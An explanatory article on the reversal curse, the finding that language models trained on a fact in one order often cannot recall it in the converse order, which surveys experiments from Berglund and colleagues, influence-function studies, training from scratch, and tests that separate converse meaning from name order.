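# Why language models learn ordered relations in one direction but not the converse

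## What does it mean to learn a relation in one direction only?

Language models can learn a fact about two people or things and be able to recall the second from the first, but not the first from the second. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* and gave its best-known example, using OpenAI's GPT-4. The model correctly answered "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" when asked "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but failed to answer "Tom Cruise" when asked "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

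This is odd because both questions depend on the same fact. Anyone who can answer the first, and who understands the words "mother" and "son", seems to have everything needed to answer the second. People do find some things harder backwards, such as reciting the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no human ordering effect as stark as the one in their models. The same asymmetry appeared across their set of more than 1,500 celebrity children and parents, not just for one obscure name.

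Newer models still show a gap. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) put GPT-5's recall at 82.9% for questions in the direct order and 74% for reversed ones. The Cruise question is probably now useless as a test. According to Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, a page from an online course, people discussed the example so much after 2023 that the missing sentence is now widely available online.

### Relations and their converses

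A binary relation is a way for one thing to stand to another, such as being its parent, being larger than it, or coming before it. The Open Logic Project's textbook chapter *Relations* defines a binary relation as a set of ordered pairs. "Less than" on the natural numbers is the set of all pairs (n, m) with n < m, so it contains (2, 5) but not (5, 2).

The converse of a relation, also called its inverse, is what results from flipping every pair. Formally, for a relation R with converse R⁻¹,

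$$R^{-1}(x, y) \iff R(y, x).$$

"Greater than" is the converse of "less than", and "child of" is the converse of "parent of". Restating a fact using the converse relation preserves its information. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) explains, for x to bear a relation to y is the same thing as for y to bear the converse relation to x, so one can never hold without the other. A language model can nevertheless learn one without the other.

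A relation is symmetric if it is its own converse. "Married to" is symmetric, because if x is married to y, then y is married to x. "Loves" is not symmetric, because x may love y whether or not y loves x. "Taller than" is asymmetric, which means it can never hold in both directions between the same two people.

A strict order is a relation that is irreflexive (nothing bears it to itself), asymmetric and transitive (if x bears it to y, and y to z, then x bears it to z). "Less than" is the standard example. "Parent of" is irreflexive and asymmetric but not transitive, because a parent's parent is a grandparent. Any two distinct numbers are comparable, so each number has a place on a single scale, and the places of two numbers determine both which is less and which is greater. Parenthood has no such scale, since even two people's ages don't determine whether one is the other's mother.

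Family words carry information about sex as well as descent. In *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) treat "mother" and "father" as sub-relations of "parent". Strictly, "A is the father of B" implies that B is A's child, and implies that B is A's son only if we also know that B is male. Experimenters often ignore this. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use father and son as a converse pair, which is harmless because they invented the families and wrote all the text about them.

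### What training does with a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, write the probability of a whole text of L tokens as the product of these predictions:

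$$p(x^1 x^2 \dots x^L) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1}).$$

In next-token training, the model predicts each token of an existing text from the tokens before it. Gradient descent then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the actual next token. A model trained this way is called autoregressive.

Training on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" raises the probability of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is". The second question from the opening depends on the probability of "Tom Cruise" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is", which the sentence doesn't directly train. Here Tom Cruise is the source, the name that came first in training, and Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the target. A forward query contains the source and has the target as its answer, while a reverse query swaps the two.

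The network is usually a transformer, which keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) at each token's position and updates it at every layer. Attention heads update the vectors by moving information between positions, and in an autoregressive model they move it only from earlier positions to later ones. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers update the vector at each position separately. After the main round of training, developers and researchers often fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts. Most experimenters use fine-tuning to teach a model a new fact under controlled conditions.

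A model can draw on facts stored in its weights during training or facts given in its context, meaning the prompt and any earlier conversation. The reversal curse concerns facts stored in the weights. Berglund and colleagues showed GPT-3 models of four sizes three worked examples, then gave them a statement in the prompt and asked for its reverse. The models scored 100% in seven of eight conditions and 96.67% in the eighth. After fine-tuning on invented facts of the same kind, GPT-3 scored about zero on the reverse query.

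Letting a model reason before it answers only partly makes up for this. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports some gain from such reasoning on strict reversals, but having the fact in the prompt still worked best. Jeon and colleagues plausibly explain that reasoning helps a model use evidence already in its context but does not guarantee that the model can retrieve that evidence from its weights.

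*How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse*, a forum comment on the paper, advises anyone trying the Cruise experiment to ask the two questions in separate conversations and to keep the child's name out of the second. Otherwise the first exchange is still in the context when the model gets the second question, and the model can copy the answer from it.

### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

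"The model can't reverse the relation" may mean several things. Suppose that a model's training data contain the sentence "Ruth Adler is the mother of Simon Crane", many times over and always in that order, and nothing else that links the two. (The surnames differ on purpose. A shared one would give half the answer away.) Four completions then test different things:

| Prompt to complete | Relation word | Order of the names |
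|---|---|---|
| "Ruth Adler is the mother of ..." | as trained | as trained |
| "Ruth Adler's son is ..." | converse | as trained |
| "Simon Crane's mother is ..." | as trained | reversed |
| "Simon Crane is the son of ..." | converse | reversed |

The last two prompts require the model to recall the source from the target, producing "Ruth Adler" when given only Simon's name. "Simon Crane's mother is ..." repeats the relation word from training, so a failure there can't come from not knowing what a son is.

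The prompt "Ruth Adler's son is ..." tests a different skill: using the converse word while the names keep their order. The model needs to have learned from other families how "mother" and "son" are related, but it still goes from Ruth's name to Simon's, as it did in training. Zhu and colleagues therefore count this as a forward query. A tester who looked only at the change from "mother" to "son" would mistake a correct answer for proof that the model can recall the fact in reverse.

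Another task is to recognise the converse of a fact stated in the prompt. If the prompt contains the sentence about Ruth and Simon, the model only has to read it the other way round. The GPT-3 results suggest that this is easy, and it mostly is for large models when the fact is plainly worded. Small models can find it much harder. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, prompts of the form "A is the father of B. B is the son of ..." and it completed 6% of them correctly. After further training on synthetic text about 50,000 invented families, it completed 99% correctly. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) calls the small-model failure the "in-context reversal curse". The name is slightly confusing, because the original reversal curse is defined as a failure on facts that are not in the context.

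Larger models can fail here too if the test is awkward enough. In *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2023) told models that "(x, has part, y)" meant that y has a part called x, the reverse of its usual meaning. GPT-4 then did worse than chance at matching the notation to English sentences, apparently because it kept using the usual meaning. Efeoglu and Paschke showed five small open models a sentence and asked for the relation from one person in it to the other. On one set of sentences, Llama-3.1-8B had a macro-F1 score, which gives each relation equal weight, of 67% in one direction and 25% in the other.

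Some of the error in those last figures is probably disagreement about notation. In a sentence about Niels Bohr "and his son Aage", the answer key gives "child" as the relation from Aage to Niels. But some of the prompts define "child" as running from the parent to the child, and by that definition the answer should be "father".

The remaining ability is comparing items on a scale in either direction. "Is Ruth older than Simon?" and "Is Simon younger than Ruth?" are converse questions, and a model could answer both without ever having seen the two names together. If it has learned from separate texts that Ruth was born in 1950 and Simon in 1979, it can compare the two years. An internal code that gives each item a position on one scale, such as birth year, is called a rank representation.

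So a model trained only on the sentence about Ruth might well complete "Ruth Adler's son is ...", compare the two ages in both directions, and answer any question about the pair when the sentence is in the prompt, but fail to complete "Simon Crane's mother is ..." without it. A weak model that had memorised the fact in both orders could answer the reverse query but fail to infer the converse from a prompt about an unfamiliar family.

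Zhu and colleagues trained small models from scratch and found that two of these abilities can each appear without the other. Models trained on about 2,000 invented families could score above 95% on converse-word questions about facts in their weights, with the names in trained order, but near zero on the same kind of inference about new names in the prompt. Models trained on 200,000 families learned the general rule and applied it to new names, but their accuracy on the facts in their weights fell below 5%. That drop probably occurred because a small network runs out of room for names, and adding layers restored much of the accuracy.

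### When a reversal is valid

Swapping the two ends of a true sentence does not always give another true sentence. A dog is a mammal, but it doesn't follow that a mammal is a dog. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this example to test for the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A model reasons correctly if it answers "no" when asked whether an animal that is a mammal is necessarily a dog.

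"Converse" has two senses in logic. The converse of a statement swaps its terms, so "all dogs are mammals" becomes "all mammals are dogs", which may be true or false regardless of whether the original is true. In the other sense, if one thing has a relation to another, the second always has the converse relation to the first. For example, if dogs are a kind of mammal, then mammals include dogs.

Berglund and colleagues describe the reversal curse as a failure to get from "A is B" to "B is A", where "is" expresses identity, as in "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space". The swap is valid for identity statements but not for English sentences in general, and *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects that natural sentences are rarely reversible. For example, saying that a mental illness is the same as a physical illness makes a different point from saying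 that a physical illness is the same as a mental one. This is a fair objection to the "A is B" formula, and it may even help explain why models don't swap freely, but it is much weaker against a test that uses a real converse. Jeon and colleagues avoid the problem by writing the trained fact as A R B and its converse as B R⁻¹ A, and they warn that a test without a valid inverse may reward "over-reversal".

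Exact recall also needs a one-to-one relation. A person has one biological mother, but a mother may have several children, so "name a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" can have several right answers. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) quantifies this difference. If K equally likely sources share one target, the forward answer is certain, while the reverse answer has an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of log K. With four children, that is two bits, and a perfect predictor naming one child would match the answer key a quarter of the time. Berglund and colleagues allowed for siblings by asking GPT-4 for a child ten times and counting a success if the celebrity came up at least once. For their invented facts, they avoided this problem by using descriptions meant to fit exactly one person.

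When the converse is true and has a single right answer, a gap between the two directions needs another explanation, and Berglund and colleagues considered three. The training data may contain fewer sentences in which the parent's name comes before the celebrity's. Next-token training may change the weights so that B becomes more likely after A without making A more likely after B. Or the network may store a fact as a one-way link in its MLP layers, from one name to what the model has learned about it.

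## What happens when a model is taught a fact in one order?

Researchers need to know what a model was trained on to choose between these explanations. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training data put Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name before her son's, so the model's failure on that question could have several causes. Berglund and colleagues therefore used invented facts for their main experiments, which they could include in the training data in only one order.

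### Experiment 1: invented celebrities

GPT-4 wrote the facts, each pairing a name with a description. One was that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". The experimenters randomly divided the facts into three sets of 30. In one set the name always came before the description, and in another the description always came first. The third set gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, and served only as a hint that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases for each order it appeared in, all keeping that order and varying only the wording, which made 3,600 short documents in total.

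Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on these documents at four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, with three runs per size. They then tested the one-way facts using questions and sentence openings that were not in the training data, ten for each fact, and counted an answer only if it matched exactly. The largest model got these scores:

| Order in training | Forward query | Reverse query |
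|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50.0% score is lower than the 96.7% score partly because descriptions are harder than names to reproduce word for word. Strict marking might also partly explain the 0.1% score, where the right answer was a description, but it can't explain the 0.0% score, where the right answer was just a name.

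The model also had no general difficulty with questions that give a description and ask for a name. It answered 96.7% of them correctly for celebrities whose descriptions had come first in training. For those whose names had come first, it did worse than the 3.3% expected from guessing at random among the 30 correct names. It was probably answering with names from the description-first set, which it had been trained to produce but which were always wrong here.

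### Did the model learn anything in reverse?

A score of zero doesn't prove that the model learned nothing. It might have a weak memory of the reversed fact, too weak to make the right name its top answer. In that case the right name should still be more probable than a wrong one. Berglund and colleagues checked this for the 30 name-first facts, by comparing

$$\log P(n \mid d) \quad \text{with} \quad \log P(n' \mid d),$$

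where d is a description, n is the name that belongs to it, and n′ is a name picked at random from the fine-tuning data. They averaged each figure over the ten test prompts.

In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right names and −10.28 for the random ones. Both correspond to a probability of roughly 1 in 30,000. A name the model had learned would have a log-probability near zero. Across all twelve runs, tests for a difference in means and in distributions found no significant difference, and the lowest p-value was 0.07.

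The right name was slightly less probable than the random one in eleven of the twelve runs. This may be an artefact, because if some of the random names came from the description-first set, the model had practice in producing them, which would bias the comparison against the right name. With only 30 facts per run, the test could also miss a very small effect. But it would have detected anything close to ordinary learning, so the zero scores don't come from a model that had learned the answer but didn't produce it.

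Berglund and colleagues note that a model could in principle have inferred the reversed fact without expressing it, because language models learn to predict what people would write, which isn't always what is true. No test of outputs can fully exclude this. It would be strange, though, since the same model readily answered the same questions about other celebrities.

This is a failure even at predicting text. People state things in different orders, so a corpus that contains "A is B" is more likely than chance to also contain "B is A". A good learner would pick up on this pattern and raise the probability of "B is A" after training on "A is B", but the fine-tuned models didn't.

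### What failed to help

Berglund and colleagues tried to get rid of the effect by varying the batch size (how many documents go into each update of the weights) and the learning rate (how large each update is). They tested 20 combinations on the smallest GPT-3 and 12 on a 7-billion-weight version of Llama-1, Meta's language model. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero throughout. All four sizes of GPT-3 failed alike, which is some reason to doubt that scale alone would help.

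The paraphrases were an attempt to fix this, because the group's earlier work had found that a model makes better use of a fact after seeing it in many wordings. They helped only in the trained order, even with more data. With 100 facts per set and 100 paraphrases of each, or 40,000 documents, the smallest GPT-3 got 99.9% on forward queries about the description-first facts and 0.0% on reverse queries about either set.

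Another attempt used prompt tuning, which trains a short sequence of vectors placed before the text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Berglund and colleagues used it to teach Llama-1 a single fact in 30 wordings. Afterwards, the model was no more likely to predict the name from the correct description than from a description of someone else.

The third set of facts, given in both orders, didn't help either, but it contained only 30 facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) used far more in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They trained a transformer from scratch on an artificial world of 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with its own converse. The training data contained 19,800 facts in both orders and 200 in the forward order only. With ordinary next-token training, the model still scored near zero on reverse queries about those 200. So a model can train on thousands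 of facts in both orders and still fail to reverse facts of the same kind that it learned in only one.

### Experiment 3: instructions

The facts in Experiment 1 all linked a name to a description. To test whether the effect extended beyond such facts, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1 models of three sizes on instructions for answering questions. One question asked for the model's favourite book as a child, and the instructed answer was "Charlotte's Web". They trained half of the models on instructions that put the question first ("Answer [question] with [answer]") and the other half on instructions that put the answer first ("Answer with [answer] when you see [question]").

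The training data contained an instruction for each of 1,100 questions. For 1,000 of them, it also contained an example of the question followed by the answer that the instruction called for. On the remaining 100 questions, models trained on instructions that put the question first got more than 80% right, while those trained on instructions that put the answer first got less than 7%.

Even the 7% score is probably luck. Each answer suits its question, so a model that picks a plausible answer from its training data will sometimes be right. The score varied between 0 and 7% during training without settling.

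This experiment is in one way a cleaner test of order than the one with the celebrities. The two instructions mean the same thing but differ in which piece of text comes first. Neither contains a relation word like "mother" that the model would have to swap for its converse. The models also saw 1,000 demonstrations of how to follow an instruction.

### Evidence from influence functions

Two other groups published evidence in August and September 2023 that the reversal curse is not just a quirk of fine-tuning. This evidence matters because fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences is a poor imitation of the main round of training, in which a model reads an enormous amount of varied text.

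Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, wanted to know which training texts are responsible for a given output. The direct way to find out is to add a text to the training data, train the model again and see what changes, but this costs far too much for a large model. An influence function estimates the answer with calculus. Suppose a text z gets a tiny extra weight ε in training, and f is the log-probability of some completion after some prompt. Then the change in f is approximately

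$$\Delta f \approx -\varepsilon \, \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z).$$

Here L(z) is the model's prediction error on z, and the two gradients (∇) describe how f and L respond to small changes in the weights. The matrix H holds the second derivatives of the error on the whole training set, and it corrects for how much each change would increase the error on the other training texts. A text has a large positive influence if changing the weights to make it easier to predict also makes the completion more probable.

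Grosse and colleagues applied an approximate version of this to models with up to 52 billion weights. They first looked at real training texts. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington", the most influential texts consistently mentioned the office before the name.

They then wrote their own test sentences about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. The prompt gave the office and the completion was the name. Sentences in that order had a strong influence, however the experimenters reworded them. Sentences that began with "Zorald Pfaff" had much less, and the influence that remained stayed the same when the experimenters deleted the part about the presidency. The reversed sentence therefore made the name more probable as a string of letters, without linking it to the office. Test sentences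 about an invented substance called gleem, with two invented ingredients, showed the same pattern.

The effect extends beyond statements of fact. For a prompt that asked for an English passage to be translated into Mandarin, the most influential training texts mostly put the English before the Mandarin. Swapping the two languages in these texts cut their influence by at least a factor of ten. The drop was smaller in one modified example, from 0.116 to 0.030, but Mandarin text with no English scored 0.020, so the English added little when it came after the Mandarin.

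Influence functions estimate the effect of a small change to a model that has already finished training, and Grosse and colleagues warn that these estimates could miss changes that build up less directly over a long training run. Their calculation also covered only the MLP layers, so it wouldn't detect a reverse link that formed in the attention heads. Still, their result adds to the experiments on GPT-3 because it comes from pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned.

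### Training from scratch

In *Physics of Language Models*, which appeared within days of the paper by Berglund and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided both problems by training models from scratch on text they controlled, which consisted of biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography always began with the person's name, and its six sentences covered the person's date and place of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work.

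Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models to answer reverse questions, such as who was born on a certain date in a certain town. They used 50,000 of these people for training and tested the models on the other 50,000. Accuracy in the test was near zero, even on the easiest question, which listed all six facts about a person and asked only for a first name.

When each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled, models correctly answered more than 96% of forward questions after fine-tuning. Neither the rewording nor repeating the full name at the start of every sentence helped them answer reverse questions. Models about five times larger, trained on biographies of 5 million people, also failed to answer reverse questions.

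One change did work. When Allen-Zhu and Li moved the name to a later sentence, so that some of the facts came before it, accuracy on the same questions rose. The models could evidently store the names and understand the questions. (As Allen-Zhu and Li point out, this is no longer a reverse query, because the facts now come first in training as well.)

They also tested GPT-4 on Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. They offer this only as an illustration, because they didn't know what GPT-4 was trained on. It is still a good one, since almost every copy of a novel has its sentences in the same order. With Bible verses, GPT-4 could produce the preceding verse by writing out the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. This works because each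 verse's number comes before its text, so the model is still recalling in the forward direction.

Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period". Their experiments support this for models that read the facts in one order and learn by ordinary next-token training, but later work has found that it does not hold for all training data.

### Newer models

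The basic result has held up on newer models, though mostly small ones. Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated the celebrity experiment with Google's Gemma-3 4B, released in 2025. They trained it on some facts in both orders and others in only one. When they tested the one-way facts in reverse, its accuracy was near zero. It did no better with made-up words, either in comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" or in statements that placed made-up kinds of thing in larger categories.

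Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a second replication in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They matched real first names at random to make 100 husbands and wives, and did the same for parents and children. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on one direction only. The model learned its training data perfectly, but its accuracy on reverse queries stayed around zero. That accuracy rose to about 50% when they added sentences to the training data that contained no reversed facts, the kind of result that Allen-Zhu and Li had ruled out with their "period".

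These models have 4 billion and 1 billion weights, and neither group fine-tuned a model close to the 2026 frontier. The evidence that size makes no difference still comes largely from the flat results for GPT-3. GPT-5's fairly narrow gap on real facts doesn't settle whether size matters, because its training data may well contain many of those facts in both orders. Berglund, Tong and colleagues presented their paper in a forum post, and in the discussion under it one of them said that the reversal curse is probably not a big deal in practice, partly because training data can contain facts in both orders. The same person also took nobody having noticed the curse earlier as a sign that it doesn't hold models back much.

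### Do people have the same trouble?

People show a similar asymmetry to some extent. Berglund and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which people recalled material less well backwards than forwards. According to their summary, Li and Lewandowsky found in 1995 that changing the visual and spatial features of the study material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that the two depend on different mechanisms. Berglund and colleagues also mention research showing that other primates often fail to apply what they learned from one order of events to the opposite order.

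Anyone who knows a poem by heart can try a similar test by picking a line and trying to recall the one before it. In the forum discussion, one of the authors guessed that people do learn in one direction, citing the difficulty of reciting poems backwards, but called the idea "highly speculative". Allen-Zhu and Li also accept that reverse search can be hard for people, so they included tests with Chinese idioms and poems that, they say, many high-school graduates in China would find simple. GPT-4 still had great difficulty with these tests.

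But the comparison with backward recall is loose. Reciting a list backwards means keeping track of a whole sequence and producing it in a new order. In Experiment 1, the model had to give one name in response to one description, which is a much easier task for a person. The *Pride and Prejudice* test is closer to reciting a list backwards, and most readers would do badly on it too.

The effect is also larger in the models than in people. People are slower and less accurate when they recall a fact in reverse, but the models in Experiment 1 couldn't do it at all. Someone who had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies" but couldn't recall his name would probably still pick it out from a pair of names. The fine-tuned models assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

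It's less clear that this reflects a better way of learning from the same experience. A person who reads a new fact can remember the sentence, think about it later and restate it the other way round. The models in these experiments only had their weights updated. One commenter on the forum post objected that the brain may also practise using later parts of what it has taken in to predict earlier ones. If so, people would be getting the reverse training that Berglund and colleagues deliberately withheld from their models.

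## Is the difficulty in the meaning of the converse or in the order of the names?

A model might fail a reverse query because it hasn't learned that "son of" is the converse of "father of". Or it might have learned this but be unable to retrieve the name that came first in training when given the name that came second. If the meaning is the problem, the model should also fail when the fact is in its prompt, and it should do better with relations like "friend of", which are their own converse. If the order is the problem, it should fail even when the question repeats the relation word from training.

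### Reversal within the prompt

The GPT-3 models that Berglund and colleagues tested could reverse a fact given in their prompt but not one learned through fine-tuning. This seems to place the difficulty in the order of the names, but it doesn't show that the models know how "son" relates to "father". The facts in the prompt all used "is", which is its own converse, so the models could succeed by copying whichever half of the sentence the question left out.

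### A controlled test with invented families

Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the two hypotheses by controlling everything their models read. They generated groups of three people and their jobs. The first person was, for example, the father, husband or uncle of the second, and the second was the friend, brother or spouse of the third. For the training groups, the text contained both directions of each relation, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For 500 test groups, it contained only one direction.

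The wording varied, but every sentence about two people named the holder of the role first, as in "A is the father of B" and "A serves as B's father". Zhu and colleagues usually wrote ten paragraphs about each family, shuffled the sentences within each paragraph, and trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on the whole collection. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about only the training families, so the models learned the question format without seeing any answers about the test families.

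One set of test questions asked for facts stated in the text, such as who B's father was or what A did for a living. Another asked for the converse, which the text had left out. If the text contained only "A is the father of B", the question was "Who is the son of A?" and the answer was B. A third set used names the models had never seen and gave the fact in the prompt.

The models scored above 95% on the missing-converse questions, which keep the names in their trained order, but this is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. In a test family, each person's name came before at most one other person's name in a sentence. A model could therefore ignore the word "son" and answer with the only name that had followed A's. To rule this out, the experimenters could have asked who A's niece was and checked whether the model still answered B.

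### How the rule for new names appeared

The models improved abruptly on questions about new names, which don't depend on memorised families. Their accuracy at completing prompts like "A is the father of B. B is the son of ..." was near zero with 2,000 training families, 18% with 5,000 and 95% with 10,000. They needed more than 20,000 families when the same prompt was phrased as a question. The pretrained GPT-2 small also improved abruptly. It was still at 38% after 30,000 families, then jumped to 99%.

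The models needed both many families and varied wording to do well on converses. With 10,000 families, accuracy on converses was 13.5% with one paragraph about each family, 66.6% with five, and 95% with ten. With only 2,000 families, extra paragraphs didn't improve accuracy on converses, even at 100 per family.

Two-layer models could reach about 85% on these completions while answering almost none of the missing-converse questions about memorised families correctly. In a longer run with 20,000 families, a twelve-layer model also learned to handle new names first. This order reverses the usual account of "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and learns the general rule much later.

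It's less clear what the rule was. The prompt contained only two names, so a model could get the right answer by giving the name that wasn't the subject of the unfinished sentence. Zhu and colleagues accept that such shallow matching might solve some of the questions.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a relation that needs three names. If A is the father of B, and B is the father of C, then A is the grandfather of C. Accuracy was near zero with 50,000 families and 47.6% with 100,000. The second figure is about what a model would score by choosing at random between B and C, though they treat it as another sharp improvement.

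### Forward and reverse questions compared

In the most direct test of order, Zhu and colleagues took the fact "A is the father of B" and asked models both "A is the father of who?" and "Who is the father of B?" Both questions use the trained word "father", so neither requires the models to understand the converse, but the models did far worse on the reverse question.

The models did about as badly in reverse on symmetric relations as on the others. If the problem were a missing converse word, they should have done better on friendship, which uses the same word in both directions, than on father and son. A model might still fail to learn that friendship is symmetric, but these models handled friendship well in the forward direction.

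Reverse accuracy wasn't zero, however. Zhu and colleagues mostly plot these results without giving the numbers, but they report that accuracy on questions like "Who is the father of B?" peaked at about 50%, much better than GPT-3 did after fine-tuning on invented celebrities.

The shuffled paragraphs probably explain the difference. A paragraph might mention B's job or B's friend before the sentence about B's father, and by chance B's name came before A's in half of the paragraphs. The model then had to predict A's name after seeing B's, which trained it in the reverse direction. The experiment fixed the order of names within sentences but not within paragraphs, so it probably understates the effect of text that always gives the names in the same order.

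The experiment with jobs is less informative. Zhu and colleagues included both orders in the training text ("chef is the job of A" and "A's occupation is chef") and found nearly equal accuracy on what they call forward and reverse questions. They conclude that seeing both orders largely removes the gap. But their examples of the two question types are "What is the job of Gregory Joel Henderson?" and "Gregory Joel Henderson's job is what?" Both give the person and ask for the job, so neither tests whether the model can get from a job to a person. (A proper reverse question would be hard to write, because many people shared each of the 300 jobs.)

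A last comparison used the same families but a different training method. Zhu and colleagues trained a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Its accuracy was about the same in both directions, averaging about 4% higher on reverse questions. Jeon and colleagues also describe the reversal failure as much weaker in such models. Since both kinds of model were trained on the same relations, it's hard to attribute the gap between directions to the meaning of the words. However, the training method wasn't the only difference, because Zhu and colleagues also rearranged the training text for the diffusion model, and they draw only a qualitative conclusion from the comparison.

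### Does this hold for pretrained models?

Zhu and colleagues tested their pretrained GPT-2 only on facts in the prompt, so they can't tell whether order causes its failures on facts stored in its weights. Ma and colleagues partly fill this gap with their finding that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct fails on invented married couples, because that model must have read "husband" and "wife" used as converses many times before fine-tuning.

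*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compares recall with multiple choice in much larger models. Most of the models recalled fewer answers to reverse questions than to direct ones. When they could choose from a list, reverse questions were no harder, and for nine of the thirteen models reverse questions were easier. If the models had misunderstood the converse relation, a list of names shouldn't have helped this much.

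A list of possible answers lets a model work forwards. Asked to pick Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son from four names, it can start from each name and check who that person's mother is. It would choose Tom Cruise correctly even if it had stored only the link from him to her. So the paper's interpretation, that the models know the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one, doesn't follow from the result.

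### Converse meanings in plain view

Models may still fail to understand a converse. ConvRe, a 2023 benchmark by Qi and colleagues, tests this without requiring the model to recall a fact, because the prompt defines the relation. It has 1,240 triples, such as (sword, has part, hilt), covering 17 relations. It excludes symmetric relations, as well as relations like "native language", where a model could infer the answer from the types of the two things.

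A typical question defined the triple (x, has part, y), gave the query (?, has part, hilt), and offered two English translations. Under the ordinary definition, the query is for something that has a hilt. If the triple is redefined to mean that y has a part called x, the query is for something that is part of a hilt. A second task went from English to triples.

GPT-4 scored 98.7% when translating triples into English with ordinary definitions and 22.7% with redefined ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the low score indicates that GPT-4 had learned the usual meaning of "has part" and tended to keep using it after the redefinition. Google's Flan-T5 XXL showed a larger gap when translating English into triples, with 97.8% on ordinary definitions and 4.8% on redefined ones. Some of the weakest models stayed near 50% on both, probably because they were guessing.

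Qi and colleagues then replaced the familiar phrase with "relation R" for every relation. On a subset of the questions, GPT-4's score with redefined relations rose to 56.1%, compared with 98.5% for ordinary ones. So the wording "has part" caused much of the difficulty, but not all of it. GPT-4 still seems to have treated the first item in a triple as the subject of the sentence, a habit that concerns order as much as meaning.

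GPT-4 could do the task with enough help. With three worked examples, it scored only 22.9% on a harder version of the test, but it reached 93% when the examples included step-by-step reasoning and a warning about the order of the entities. The same help got it to only 52.7% on the task of turning English into triples. These results are for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and are weak evidence of what current models can do.

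Models also make errors on ordinary relations between words. *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026) tested whether models could name the relation between two words, in each direction, from their dictionary definitions. For antonyms, the models got both directions right in 50% of cases without examples and 73% with five examples. For hypernyms, where one word names a broader category than the other, the figures were 22% and 18%. The models most often got one direction right and the other wrong.

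Antonymy is symmetric, so a model can get both directions right by giving the same answer twice. For hypernyms, it has to work out which word is broader and change its answer when the question is reversed. This difficulty comes from the meaning of the converse and has nothing to do with which name came first in training. Models make a similar error when they extract facts from text. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) lists it among the typical errors in a manual check of 50 mistakes. A model gave the relation from a region to a place it contains instead of the relation from a place to the region it is part of.

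### Father or child?

Efeoglu and Paschke tested this kind of labelling on a larger scale, with 5,457 sentences and 27 relation labels. The sentences come from two collections, FewRel and TekGen, whose facts match entries in the public database Wikidata. Each fact links two entities, the "head" and the "tail". They asked five small open models for the relation from head to tail and, in a separate question, from tail to head. The options were the right relation, its converse and an unrelated one. In half of the tests, the options came with descriptions based on Wikidata's.

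These are the macro-F1 scores on FewRel with the original names:

| Model | Head to tail, no descriptions | Tail to head, no descriptions | Head to tail, with descriptions | Tail to head, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 52.9% | 32.0% | 67.5% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 36.6% | 47.7% | 40.2% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 2.7% | 24.9% | 69.6% |
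| Mistral-7B | 2.3% | 2.0% | 14.4% | 11.8% |

Llama's scores of 24.7% and 67.3% may be weaker evidence than they seem that it understands relations in one direction and not the other, because the answer key may be unreliable. For the sentence about Niels Bohr and his son Aage, the key has "child", but the description in the prompt calls for "father".

The mix-up may have come from the database query that Efeoglu and Paschke print. It looks for relations in both directions, but its output doesn't record which direction each one came from. They report checking the directions against Wikidata, so it's unclear how many of the other labels have the same problem.

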